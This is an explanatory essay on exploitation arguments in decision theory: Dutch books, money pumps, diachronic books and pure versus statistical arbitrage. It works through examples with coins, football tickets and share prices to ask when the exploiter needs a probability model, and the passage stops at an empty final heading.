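# Do exploitation arguments for rational agents depend on the exploiter's probability model?

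## What is an exploitation argument, and where can a probability model enter it?

An exploitation argument is an argument that a pattern of belief or preference is irrational because someone could profit from it at the agent's expense. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have used such arguments for about a century. Dutch-book arguments are about belief. According to these arguments, an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Money-pump arguments are about preference. They describe an agent that makes a series of trades, each of which it finds acceptable, and ends up having paid for something it could have kept for free. The exploiter is whoever offers the bets or trades.

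Only some of these losses are certain. A dealer who finds the same share at two prices on two exchanges can buy it on the cheaper one, sell it on the other and keep the difference, without any view of what the share is worth. A dealer who believes that a share is overpriced can sell it and wait. This makes money on average if the belief is right, though the dealer may still lose on this particular share, and it loses money on average if the belief is wrong. The question is which exploitation arguments resemble the trade between two exchanges and which depend on a probability model that may be wrong.

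Some writers on AI safety predict that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. They argue that a system that didn't would keep losing resources to anyone able to exploit it. If some of that loss occurs only when the exploiter's probabilities are right, the prediction needs both a theorem and evidence about real exploiters and their models.

### Credences, quotes and states

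An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered measuring credence by how strongly a person feels a belief, but he gave up the idea because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of someone eating a slice of bread, who is very sure that it will nourish and not poison them but has no particular feeling about it. Ramsey instead measured the degree of a belief by, roughly, how far its holder is prepared to act on it. Bets are useful for this because they are actions with numerical odds.

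The usual way to measure an agent's credence in an event is with a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent's quote is the price at which it will buy or sell that ticket. The agent has to name the price before it learns whether it will be buying or selling, and Gillies uses a share dealer to explain why. A dealer who knows that the customer wants to sell can gain by naming a price below what the dealer thinks the share is worth, and a dealer who knows that the customer wants to buy can gain by naming a price above it. A dealer who doesn't know which the customer wants has to give an honest opinion. Real dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling, so the single quote is an idealisation. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that even an honest quote can misstate a credence, since someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may gamble at otherwise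 unreasonable odds for a chance of getting it.

A state is one complete way the things being bet on could turn out. A single coin toss has two states, and a pair of tosses has four. Quotes are coherent if at least one probability distribution over the states fits them all. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster in the Sahara who quotes 0.9 for rain tomorrow and 0.1 for no rain is coherent, though almost certainly wrong. Quoting 0.9 and 0.2 would be incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

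A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose in every state. The central theorem, which takes only elementary algebra to prove, is that an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its quotes are incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this danger only in passing. His essay, "Truth and Probability", came out in 1931, the year after he died. Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently. He said he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Gillies concludes that Ramsey never heard of de Finetti, and that de Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. In his 1937 essay, known in English as *Foresight*, de Finetti used "coherent" and "incoherent" in the sense above. Later philosophers often call the exploiter the "bookie". Hájek observes that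 this can mislead, since at a racetrack the bookie posts the odds, whereas here the agent does.

### Preferences over lotteries

Money-pump arguments start from preferences. A lottery, in this literature, is any probability distribution over final outcomes, so the certainty of an apple counts as one and so does a one-in-three chance of $3 million. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent's preferences fit some assignment of numbers u, called utilities, to the outcomes. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

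EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, preferences take this form if they satisfy four axioms. The violations below come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and whom a small bonus on either side would not sway, violates it.
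- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste, cannot tell one lump of sugar from two or two from three, but prefers three lumps to one, violates it.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both. Consider a person who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, yet prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The later pair is the earlier pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each side, so the switch violates independence.
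- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, but would run no risk of death, however tiny, for the extra bar, violates it.

Philosophers dispute some of these axioms more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many deny that rationality requires completeness. They think rationality constrains the judgements an agent holds but doesn't require it to have a judgement about every pair of options.

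The classic money pump exploits an agent with cyclic preferences, who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. In their example, a university department offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the added prestige outweighs a $500 difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige. The department head starts him as an assistant professor, then lets him move up to associate for $25 and to full for another $25. Mr. S. then pays a third $25 to become an assistant professor again, which leaves him in his original job and $75 poorer.

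The department head has to know what Mr. S. prefers, but doesn't need an opinion about how likely anything is. Bets are more complicated because their payoffs depend on events that neither side controls.

### Two agents and a coin

Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a coin toss lands heads and another pays 1 if it lands tails. Agent 1 quotes 0.55 for the heads ticket and 0.50 for the tails ticket. An exploiter sells it both at those prices and collects 1.05. Exactly one ticket must win, so the exploiter pays out 1 and keeps 0.05.

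Agent 2 quotes 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails. These add up to 1 and are the right quotes for anyone who believes the coin is slightly biased towards heads. An exploiter who thinks the coin is fair values the heads ticket at 0.50, sells it to Agent 2 for 0.55, and so expects to make 0.05. If heads comes up, the exploiter pays out 1 and loses 0.45 overall.

| Exploiter's trade | Profit if heads | Profit if tails | Average profit if the coin is fair |
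|---|---|---|---|
| Sell both tickets to Agent 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Sell the heads ticket to Agent 2 | −0.45 | +0.55 | +0.05 |

If the coin is fair, the exploiter's expected profit is 0.05 from either agent, but only the expected profit from Agent 1 stays the same if the coin is biased. Let p be the probability of heads. The expected profit from Agent 1 is 0.05p + 0.05(1 − p), which equals 0.05 whatever p is. The expected profit from Agent 2 is −0.45p + 0.55(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.55 − p. This is zero if p is 0.55, as Agent 2 believes. If p is 0.60, it is −0.05, so the exploiter loses money on average.

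No combination of tickets guarantees the exploiter a profit from Agent 2. Suppose the exploiter sells Agent 2 some number a of heads tickets and b of tails tickets, counting purchases as negative sales. The profit is then 0.45(b − a) if the coin lands heads and 0.55(a − b) if it lands tails. If a and b differ, the exploiter gains on one outcome and loses on the other, and if they are equal, the profit is zero either way.

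Agent 1 suffers model-free exploitation: trades that leave the agent worse off in every state, so that no probabilities are needed to show the loss. Agent 2 is open only to model-dependent exploitation: trades that cost the agent something only on average, under a probability distribution P that may be wrong. Write L(s) for the agent's net loss in state s. For Agent 1,

L(s) > 0 for every state s,

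whereas for Agent 2 the most an exploiter can show is that

the sum of P(s) × L(s) over all states is greater than 0, for a particular P.

A loss in every state is also an average loss under every probability model P, so one can demonstrate the loss without choosing a P.

An exploiter can be sure of a profit without having trades that win in every state. For example, an exploiter who has already seen the coin land tails can sell Agent 2 the heads ticket and be certain of making 0.55. Hájek makes the general point that a bookie who knows all the results can fleece the agent in the actual circumstances but not "come what may", since the same bets would have paid the agent if the results had been different. Gustafsson rules out exploiters who know something about the future that the agent does not, because losing to a better-informed party need not be a sign of irrationality. This is the equal-information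 condition.

### What an exploiter may have to know

Besides probabilities, an exploiter may need to know the possible states, the agent's dispositions, and its own ability to pay and to wait.

Even when exploitation is model-free, a profit "in every state" means a profit in every state on the exploiter's list, and the list can be wrong. Suppose an agent quotes 0.50 for heads and 0.45 for tails. The exploiter buys both tickets for 0.95 and collects 1 on heads or tails, but loses the whole 0.95 if the coin lands on its edge. Selling both tickets to Agent 1 is still safe in that case, since neither ticket pays and the exploiter keeps the full 1.05. Sometimes drawing up the list is a problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an observation by the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara that a Dutch book may depend on a very complicated logical truth, which the exploiter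 may not know any more than the agent does.

To profit deliberately, an exploiter also has to know the agent's quotes or preferences, because they determine the direction of the trade. Buying both tickets from Agent 1, instead of selling them, would give the agent a sure gain of 0.05. An exploiter without this knowledge could still cause the agent a loss, since Hájek notes that a bumbling or even a kindly bookie could offer the losing set of bets by accident. The exploiter also needs the agent's cooperation, because the loss is sure only if both sides place and settle all the bets, and the agent can always refuse. If Agent 1 buys the heads ticket at 0.55 and then declines the tails ticket, the exploiter is left with exactly the gamble it would have had against Agent 2. Its expected profit then depends on its probability model, whereas selling both tickets would have guaranteed a profit under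 any model.

The exploiter needs probabilities from the start against Agent 2, but knowing that the chance of heads is below 0.55 is enough. Probabilities can also enter money pumps when the goods traded are lotteries.

The exploiter's reserves matter when it profits only on average, because it can lose money first. Against Agent 1 it collects 1.05 before it owes 1, so it needs no reserves. Against Agent 2 it collects 0.55 for each heads ticket and may owe 1, so it needs 0.45 in reserve per ticket. If the coin is fair and Agent 2 keeps buying one heads ticket per toss at that price, the exploiter has a 38% chance of being behind after ten tosses and a 14% chance after a hundred. The chance falls below one in a thousand only after about a thousand tosses. An exploiter who runs out of money or patience after ten tosses may well have lost money even though Agent 2's quotes were wrong.

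## Does a Dutch book require the exploiter to know any probabilities?

In the coin example, Agent 1 was certain to lose because it paid 1.05 for two tickets, exactly one of which had to win. De Finetti's theorem extends this to any finite set of events, however they overlap. To find a winning set of bets, the exploiter needs the agent's quotes, a list of the possible states and a record of which tickets pay in each, but not the probability of any state.

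### The theorem and its converse

Call the events E₁, …, Eₙ and the agent's quotes q₁, …, qₙ. For each ticket the exploiter chooses a stake bᵢ, which is the number of tickets it buys, or minus the number it sells. Let mᵢ(s) be 1 if Eᵢ occurs in state s and 0 if it does not. The exploiter's profit in state s is then

b₁(m₁(s) − q₁) + … + bₙ(mₙ(s) − qₙ).

According to the theorem and its converse, the exploiter can choose stakes that make this profit positive in every state if and only if the quotes are incoherent.

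The converse is easier to prove: if the quotes fit a probability distribution π, so that π(Eᵢ) = qᵢ for every event, no set of bets at those quotes guarantees the exploiter a profit. The exploiter's average profit under π is the sum of the terms bᵢ(π(Eᵢ) − qᵢ), which are all zero, and a profit that averages zero cannot be positive in every state. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each published a proof in 1955. Hájek says the converse is often neglected and uses an analogy to explain why the argument needs it. Everyone who breaks the laws of probability will die, but that is no reason to obey them, because people who obey them will die too.

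A proof of the theorem can also give the size of the loss. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest profit that an exploiter can guarantee per unit staked, and use it to measure how incoherent language models are. The exploiter's problem is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

The exploiter chooses stakes b₁, …, bₙ to make g as large as possible, where the profit is at least g in every state and |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

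Every linear programme has a partner, its dual. Here the dual is:

Choose a probability distribution π to make d as small as possible, where |π(Eᵢ) − qᵢ| ≤ d for every event.

The smallest d is the distance from the agent's quotes to the nearest coherent quotes, measured by the largest change to any one quote. The claim is that the largest g equals the smallest d.

To see that g cannot be larger than d, take any stakes and any π that meet the constraints. The exploiter's profit in its worst state is no higher than its average profit under π. That average is the sum of the terms bᵢ(π(Eᵢ) − qᵢ), each at most |bᵢ| × d. Since the |bᵢ| add up to at most 1, the average is at most d.

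Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to show that the exploiter can reach d. In their argument, an opponent chooses π to minimize the exploiter's average profit. If the exploiter chooses first, the opponent puts all the probability on the exploiter's worst state, so the most the exploiter can get is the largest g. If the opponent chooses first, the exploiter puts its whole stake on the ticket whose quote is furthest from π, buying if the quote is too low and selling if it is too high. The lowest average profit the opponent can then hold the exploiter to is the smallest d. Because the average profit is linear in the stakes and linear in π, and both sides choose from closed, bounded and convex sets, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play makes no difference, so the largest g equals the smallest d.

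This proves both the theorem and its converse, because d is zero when the quotes are coherent and positive when they are not. For example, Agent 1 quotes 0.55 and 0.50 and loses 0.05 on two tickets, or 0.025 per unit staked. The nearest coherent quotes are 0.525 and 0.475, each 0.025 below Agent 1's.

### Three tickets on a football match

Suppose an agent quotes prices of 0.40 for a ticket on a home win, 0.25 for a ticket on a draw and 0.71 for a ticket on "home win or draw". The third ticket pays exactly when one of the first two pays, so given the first two quotes, the agent should value it at 0.65. The exploiter buys the first two tickets and sells the third.

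| Exploiter's trade | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "home win" at 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Buy "draw" at 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Sell "home win or draw" at 0.71 | −0.29 | −0.29 | +0.71 |
| Total | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The exploiter trades three tickets, so it makes 0.02 per unit staked. No other combination guarantees more, because the quotes 0.42, 0.27 and 0.69 are coherent and each is within 0.02 of the agent's own.

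Those three numbers are probabilities, but they serve only to prove that the exploiter cannot do better. The exploiter doesn't have to believe or calculate them. An exploiter convinced that the away side will win would make the same trades and the same profit as one convinced that it will lose.

The exploiter does depend on which tickets the agent is willing to price. Without the third ticket there is no Dutch book, since the other two prices, 0.40 and 0.25, are coherent by themselves. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

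### Coherence and accuracy

If the agent changes its quotes to 0.42, 0.27 and 0.69, it is safe from Dutch books but, like the forecaster in the Sahara, may still be badly wrong. If the home side really has a one-in-ten chance of winning, moving the home quote from 0.40 to 0.42 makes it slightly less accurate. With the new quotes the agent is, like Agent 2, open only to model-dependent exploitation. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Sure losses are also not always the worst, since, as Hájek points out, losing a penny for sure is better than running a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

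An agent's quotes can also be incoherent even though they are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of, say, 0.7 happen 70% of the time. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of weather. Half of all days are wet. Every morning a forecaster correctly quotes 1 for rain if the day will be wet and 0 if it will be dry, but it always quotes 0.5 for no rain. Both series of quotes are calibrated, but the two quotes add up to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry ones. An exploiter can therefore sell the forecaster both tickets on wet days, buy both on dry days and make 0.5 every day.

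### States and settlement

The exploiter's list of states can be wrong because of small print as well as freak events like a coin landing on its edge. Suppose the football match is a cup tie. The "home win or draw" ticket settles on the score after ninety minutes, but the other two settle after extra time. If the teams are level after ninety minutes and the away side then wins, the exploiter owes 1 on the ticket it sold and collects nothing on the two it bought. It loses 0.94 instead of making 0.06. Once the exploiter adds this state to its list, the Dutch book disappears, because the agent's quotes are coherent if the new state has probability 0.06.

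Kato observes that in automated coherence checks, assuming too few logical relations between events can only lower the measured incoherence, whereas assuming a false one can lead to a proof of the wrong thing. Similarly, an exploiter who lists too many states may miss a Dutch book, but one who lists too few may find a Dutch book that isn't there. In practice nobody can list every possible state, and an exploiter who leaves one out because it is very unlikely has begun to rely on a probability model.

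The exploiter also relies on the agent to pay. If all three tickets settle together, their debts to each other cancel out and the exploiter keeps the 0.06 it collected at the start. If the ticket the exploiter sold settles first, it may have to pay out 1 and then find that the agent has no money left.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

So far the agent has bought and sold tickets at the same price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom for one reason it might not want to. The seller of a ticket gets money now and may have to pay later, while the buyer pays now and may collect later, so the two sides of the same bet can differ in value.

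Suppose the agent betting on the football match keeps its original quotes of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.71 as midpoints, but buys each ticket at 0.05 below the midpoint and sells it at 0.05 above. The exploiter now pays 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 for the first two tickets and gets 0.66 for the third, so the old Dutch book loses 0.09 in every state. Reversing the trades loses 0.21, because the exploiter gets 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 for the first two tickets and pays 0.76 for the third.

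The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of such agents in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). An agent of this kind avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution fits between its buying and selling prices for every ticket. Here, one distribution that fits gives 0.42 to a home win and 0.27 to a draw, and another gives them 0.44 and 0.23. The agent's trading doesn't single out either one, so the agent has no single probability function, yet no exploiter can be sure of beating it. The drawback is that it refuses some trades. It will neither buy nor sell the home ticket at 0.40, even if it would gain on average by doing so.

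An agent that quotes single prices still has some freedom when it prices a new bet. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, give a version of another theorem of de Finetti's, which sets limits on the coherent prices for the new bet. The lower limit is the price of the most expensive package of existing bets that never pays more than the new one, and the upper limit is the price of the cheapest package that never pays less. They derive similar limits for arbitrage-free asset prices. If the agent's only quote is 0.42 for a home win, it can coherently quote anything from 0 to 0.42 for a home win by two or more goals. An exploiter may well think 0.40 is far too much for that second bet, but it needs football statistics to profit from this.

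### Valuing bets one at a time

The exploiter also needs the agent to judge each bet separately. Under this assumption, which Hájek calls the package principle, the value of a set of bets is the sum of their individual values. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued against it in a 1986 article, "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps". An agent who looks at the three football trades together will see that they lose 0.06 whatever happens, and can refuse them without changing what it would pay for any one of them alone.

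In a reply to Schick, Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, gives an example in which refusing the package is clearly reasonable. A man has $2. The bus costs $1, but he would prefer a $6 taxi. He is willing to risk $1 on a die landing on 6 to win $6, and he would accept the same bet on a 5. He won't accept both, since losing both would mean walking home. Writing V for the value of a bet, the Dutch book needs two equalities:

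V(bet on 5) + V(bet on 6) = V(both bets together) = V(one bet on "5 or 6").

Consistency requires the second equality because the two bets together are the same as the single bet. Schick objects to the first equality, which consistency does not require.

Armendt answers that a Dutch book illustrates a flaw he calls "divided-mind inconsistency", which means valuing the same thing in two ways at the same time. The flaw can exist even if nobody loses money. On this view, the problem in the bus fare example comes from measuring the stakes in dollars, which leaves out the walk home. If the bets pay in units of what the man values, the example no longer works.

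An agent might still dislike combined bets because combined losses weigh more heavily on it. Armendt replies that such an agent should object to doubling the stake on a single bet for the same reason. Someone who would risk $1 to win $6 should then refuse to risk $2 to win $12. But if acceptable odds change with the stake, they no longer measure a degree of belief. This objection applies to the whole betting approach, and Armendt thinks it should have been raised earlier.

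He admits that this covers only one direction, since it does not rule out an agent who values the combination at more than the sum of its parts, such as someone who overpays for a broad insurance policy compared with two narrow ones. His only answer to that case is that good examples are rare. His reply also defends the claim that incoherence is a flaw, but does not refute Schick's point about losses. An agent that checks its whole set of bets before agreeing to the next one can have incoherent quotes and never lose to a Dutch book.

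### Planned changes of belief

The bets so far all took place at one time. David Lewis devised a strategy that uses bets at different times against agents that plan to respond to evidence in the wrong way. Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. According to this argument, the right way to respond is conditioning, which means that after learning E, an agent's credence in A should equal its earlier credence in A given E. That is its earlier credence in "A and E" divided by its earlier credence in E.

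Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.50 to the home striker being fit, and 0.30 to the striker being fit and the home side winning. Its credence in a home win given a fit striker is therefore 0.60. But it plans to quote only 0.50 for a home win if it learns that the striker is fit. Before the news, the exploiter sells it three tickets, each at a price that the agent thinks fair:

- for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if the striker is fit and the home side wins
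- for 0.30, a ticket that pays 0.60 if the striker is not fit
- for 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if the striker is fit

If the striker is fit, the exploiter then buys a home ticket from the agent at the new quote.

| Exploiter's receipts and payments | Striker fit | Striker not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the three tickets | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Pay out after the news | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Buy a home ticket at 0.50 | −0.50 | no trade |
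| Profit | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The result of the match no longer affects the exploiter's net payoff. If the striker is fit and the home side wins, the exploiter collects 1 on the ticket it bought and owes 1 on the first ticket it sold.

The figures 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60 are all the agent's opinions. The striker's real chance of being fit could be 0.9 or 0.1 and the exploiter would still make 0.05. But the exploiter must know how the agent will update. If the agent conditions after all and quotes 0.60, the exploiter loses 0.05 when the striker is fit, and if the agent quotes 0.70, it loses 0.15. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that there is no sure profit unless the agent commits in advance to a particular departure from conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the exploiter can sometimes cover itself with a side bet that wins if the agent abandons its plan, but only if the agent has a definite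 probability of following the plan. The argument therefore counts against planning to update other than by conditioning, but not against an agent that simply changes its mind.

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), an agent that updates by a rule other than conditioning is open to a sure loss, and conversely, an agent that obeys the laws of probability and conditions is not. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a formula for the largest sure loss in a version with three trades. The exploiter can take up to a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. Here D is the largest gap, across all bets on the outcome, between the agent's price before the news and its price afterwards, averaged over what it might learn. If the football agent updates correctly when the striker is unfit, D is 0.05, so it can lose about 4.8% of its wealth this way.

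Conditioning protects an agent from exploitation only if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that an exploiter can otherwise make a sure profit from an agent that conditions. For example, an agent knows that at least one of the striker and the goalkeeper is fit. It gives 0.4 to both being fit, 0.3 to only the striker being fit, and 0.3 to only the goalkeeper being fit. A scout will truthfully name one fit player. Whichever name it hears, the agent divides 0.4 by 0.7 and raises its credence that both are fit to about 0.57. An exploiter who bought a ticket from the agent for 0.40 that pays 1 if both are fit can now sell it back for a sure profit of about 0.17.

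### Two people who disagree

David Christensen objected in 1991 that the same trick works on two people. Suppose a husband quotes 0.70 for a dry day and his wife quotes 0.50. An exploiter buys the ticket from her, sells it to him and makes 0.20 whatever the weather. If the couple share a bank account, the account loses that 0.20. Again the exploiter needs no forecast, but nobody would conclude that husband and wife must have the same credences. Christensen argues that an agent's present and future selves are in the same position as the couple, so a sure loss across time need not be a sign of irrationality either.

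Forgetting illustrates his point more clearly. In an example by William Talbott, a woman is 0.99 confident that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten the meal, her credence that she ate it that night will be about 0.1. An exploiter could sell her a ticket today for 0.99 that pays 1 if she ate spaghetti last night, then buy it back in a year for 0.10. She can foresee the loss, but her credences seem reasonable on both dates.

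Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. In computer science, a Byzantine fault occurs when a component gives different values to different observers, and a Byzantine failure follows if the system cannot correct the fault. Miller argues that ordinary Dutch books, books across time and books against two people all depend on Byzantine failures, so there is no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against an agent. He concedes that this ideal of rationality is not a norm for humans.

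Unlike the couple, the Lewis–Teller agent is a single mind that holds both the credence of 0.60 and the plan to quote 0.50 before the news arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a kind of inconsistency, though it resembles an ordinary contradiction less than breaking the laws of probability at a single moment does. The woman who forgets her dinner has no such plan to revise, yet the exploiter's profit from her is just as certain.

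## What separates pure arbitrage from statistical arbitrage?

Selling both coin tickets to Agent 1 is a pure arbitrage, meaning a trade that costs nothing, cannot lose and may gain. Selling Agent 2 the heads ticket because the coin seems fair is a statistical arbitrage, meaning a trade that can lose but has a positive expected profit under an estimated model. Economists' theorem about when prices allow pure arbitrage is almost the same as de Finetti's theorem about quotes.

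### The fundamental theorem of asset pricing

Suppose a market has finitely many assets and finitely many states. Asset i costs pᵢ today and will pay xᵢ(s) in state s, and traders can buy or sell any amount of it. According to the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, there is no pure arbitrage if and only if some set of numbers q(s), all greater than zero, satisfies this equation for every asset:

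pᵢ = the sum of q(s) × xᵢ(s) over all states.

The number q(s) is a state price, the cost today of receiving 1 in state s and nothing in any other state. If traders can also borrow and lend without interest, the state prices add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Economists call them risk-neutral probabilities, because a person who believed them and was indifferent to risk would find every price fair.

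Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Robust Arbitrage Conditions for Financial Markets*, derive the theorem from Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. In one version of the lemma, either the equations have a solution in which no q(s) is negative, or some portfolio pays the trader to take it on and never costs anything later, but not both. A stricter version, with every q(s) above zero, also excludes portfolios that cost nothing, never lose and sometimes gain.

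Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90, and loans carry no interest. The state price q of a rise must satisfy 120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, so q is one third. A call option is the right to buy the share on a given day at a fixed price, the strike. With a strike of 105, the option is worth 15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, so its only arbitrage-free price is 15 × ⅓ = 5.

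If someone offers 6 for this option, an exploiter can sell it, borrow 45, buy half a share for 50 and keep 1. After a rise, the half share is worth 60, which repays the loan and covers the 15 owed on the option. After a fall, the half share is worth 45, which repays the loan, and the option is worthless. The exploiter keeps the 1 either way. An exploiter who thought a rise 90% likely would make the same trade, since the figure of one third is not a forecast. But the profit is guaranteed only if the list of states includes every possible outcome, as with Dutch books. If the share ends at 150 instead, the exploiter owes 45 on the option, has only 30 left after repaying the loan, and loses 14 overall.

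### Which states are possible?

Schervish and colleagues compare the two theorems. With finitely many states, coherent quotes may fit a distribution that gives some states zero probability, but arbitrage-free prices must fit one that gives every possible state a positive probability. Every Dutch book therefore provides an arbitrage, but some arbitrages are not Dutch books.

Suppose an agent quotes 0.50 for heads, 0.50 for tails and 0 for the coin landing on its edge. These quotes are coherent, so there is no Dutch book. But the agent will give away a ticket that pays if the coin lands on its edge, and anyone who takes it cannot lose and may gain. This is an arbitrage only if the coin can land that way. Schervish and colleagues handle this with a list of "null" events, which traders treat as impossible, so the free ticket is an arbitrage unless landing on the edge is on that list.

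An exploiter who takes the ticket and is wrong about the edge loses nothing, but other mistakes about what is possible can lose money. Singh and Zhang point out that setting the probability of a fall to zero creates an arbitrage in a market that had none. In the example above, a trader who is sure that the share cannot fall can borrow 100, buy the share and expect a certain profit of 20. If it falls to 90, the trader loses 10. If the share has any chance of falling, even one in a thousand, buying it is not a pure arbitrage, though at those odds it is a very good bet.

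With infinitely many states, the two conditions can differ for another reason. Schervish and colleagues consider a ticket that pays 1/n, where n can be any positive whole number. An agent who sells it for nothing loses in every state, but the loss can be arbitrarily small. De Finetti ruled out only sure losses of at least some fixed positive amount, so the price of zero is coherent by his definition. Buying the ticket at that price is still an arbitrage whichever events are null, so the exploiter can profit without judging which events are possible.

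### Two definitions of statistical arbitrage

Statistical arbitrage grew out of pairs trading. A trader picks two shares whose prices usually move together, such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and waits for them to drift apart. The trader sells the one that looks too expensive, buys the one that looks too cheap and closes both positions when the gap narrows. If the gap widens instead, the trader loses money. Singh and Zhang report that statistical arbitrage has no universal definition, but two formal definitions show what a trader may have to know.

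Bondarenko (2003), in *Statistical Arbitrage and Securities Prices*, considers trades that cost nothing and end on a fixed date. Such a trade is a statistical arbitrage if it meets two conditions:

- its expected payoff is positive
- its expected payoff is not negative in any final state, averaging over all the ways of reaching that state.

*Generalized statistical arbitrage concepts* (2020) expresses the second condition in terms of the final price. Suppose a share starts at 100 and moves up or down by 10, twice. An exploiter buys one share at the start and sells two after the first move. It then owes one share, which it buys back at the end.

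| Path of the share price | Final price | Exploiter's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then up | 120 | 0 |
| Up, then down | 100 | +20 |
| Down, then up | 100 | −20 |
| Down, then down | 80 | 0 |

Suppose "up, then down" has a probability of 0.3 and "down, then up" has a probability of 0.2. The exploiter makes 4 on average when the share finishes at 100 and breaks even at the other two prices. The trade meets both conditions, although it loses 20 with probability 0.2. If the two probabilities are swapped, the exploiter loses on average. To choose which way to trade, the exploiter therefore has to know which route to 100 is more likely, and the distribution of final prices doesn't include that.

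Bondarenko proves that no such opportunity exists if the "pricing kernel" is path independent. The kernel is the state price divided by the state's probability, and it tends to be high where people are short of money. In this example, all four paths have a state price of 0.25 because the possible rise and fall are the same size at each move. The kernel is about 0.83 for "up, then down" and 1.25 for "down, then up", so investors pay 50% more per unit of probability for a payment on the second path, even though the share ends at 100 on both. Someone who thinks that investors should care only about the final price will conclude that these payments are mispriced, but the probabilities could be wrong, or investors could have a reason to care about the path.

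In 2004, Hogan, Jarrow, Teo and Warachka proposed a different definition, for profits that accumulate without a fixed end date. Jarrow, Teo and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Arbitrage and Market Efficiency*, restate it. Let v(t) be the trader's total profit up to time t, discounted for interest. The trading must finance itself after the start, and it has to meet four conditions:

- v(0) = 0, so the strategy costs nothing to begin. Checking this takes only current prices.
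- The expected value of v(t) tends to a positive limit. This needs the mean of the profits.
- The probability that v(t) is negative tends to zero. This needs the chance of large losses as well as the mean.
- If a loss is still possible at every finite date, the variance of v(t) divided by t tends to zero. This needs the variance.

A pure arbitrage is automatically a statistical arbitrage, since the trader can put the profit in the bank. For any other strategy, the last three conditions require a probability model that stays correct indefinitely. Jarrow and colleagues note that Bondarenko's approach also requires risk-neutral probabilities, so it suits only markets with actively traded options. Their own approach uses only the probabilities that generate the observed profits.

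Selling Agent 2 one heads ticket per toss of a fair coin meets every condition for statistical arbitrage except the one on variance. Each toss adds 0.25 to the variance, so the average variance per toss stays at 0.25 instead of falling to zero. The exploiter can fix this by gradually selling less, for example 1/n^(1/4) of a ticket on the nth toss. Its expected profit still grows without limit, but the variance grows more slowly than the number of tosses. If the chance of heads is really 0.60, the same plan almost certainly ends in a loss. Jarrow and colleagues replace the variance condition for a different reason: unexpectedly large gains increase variance, just as losses do.

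### Profit or pay for risk?

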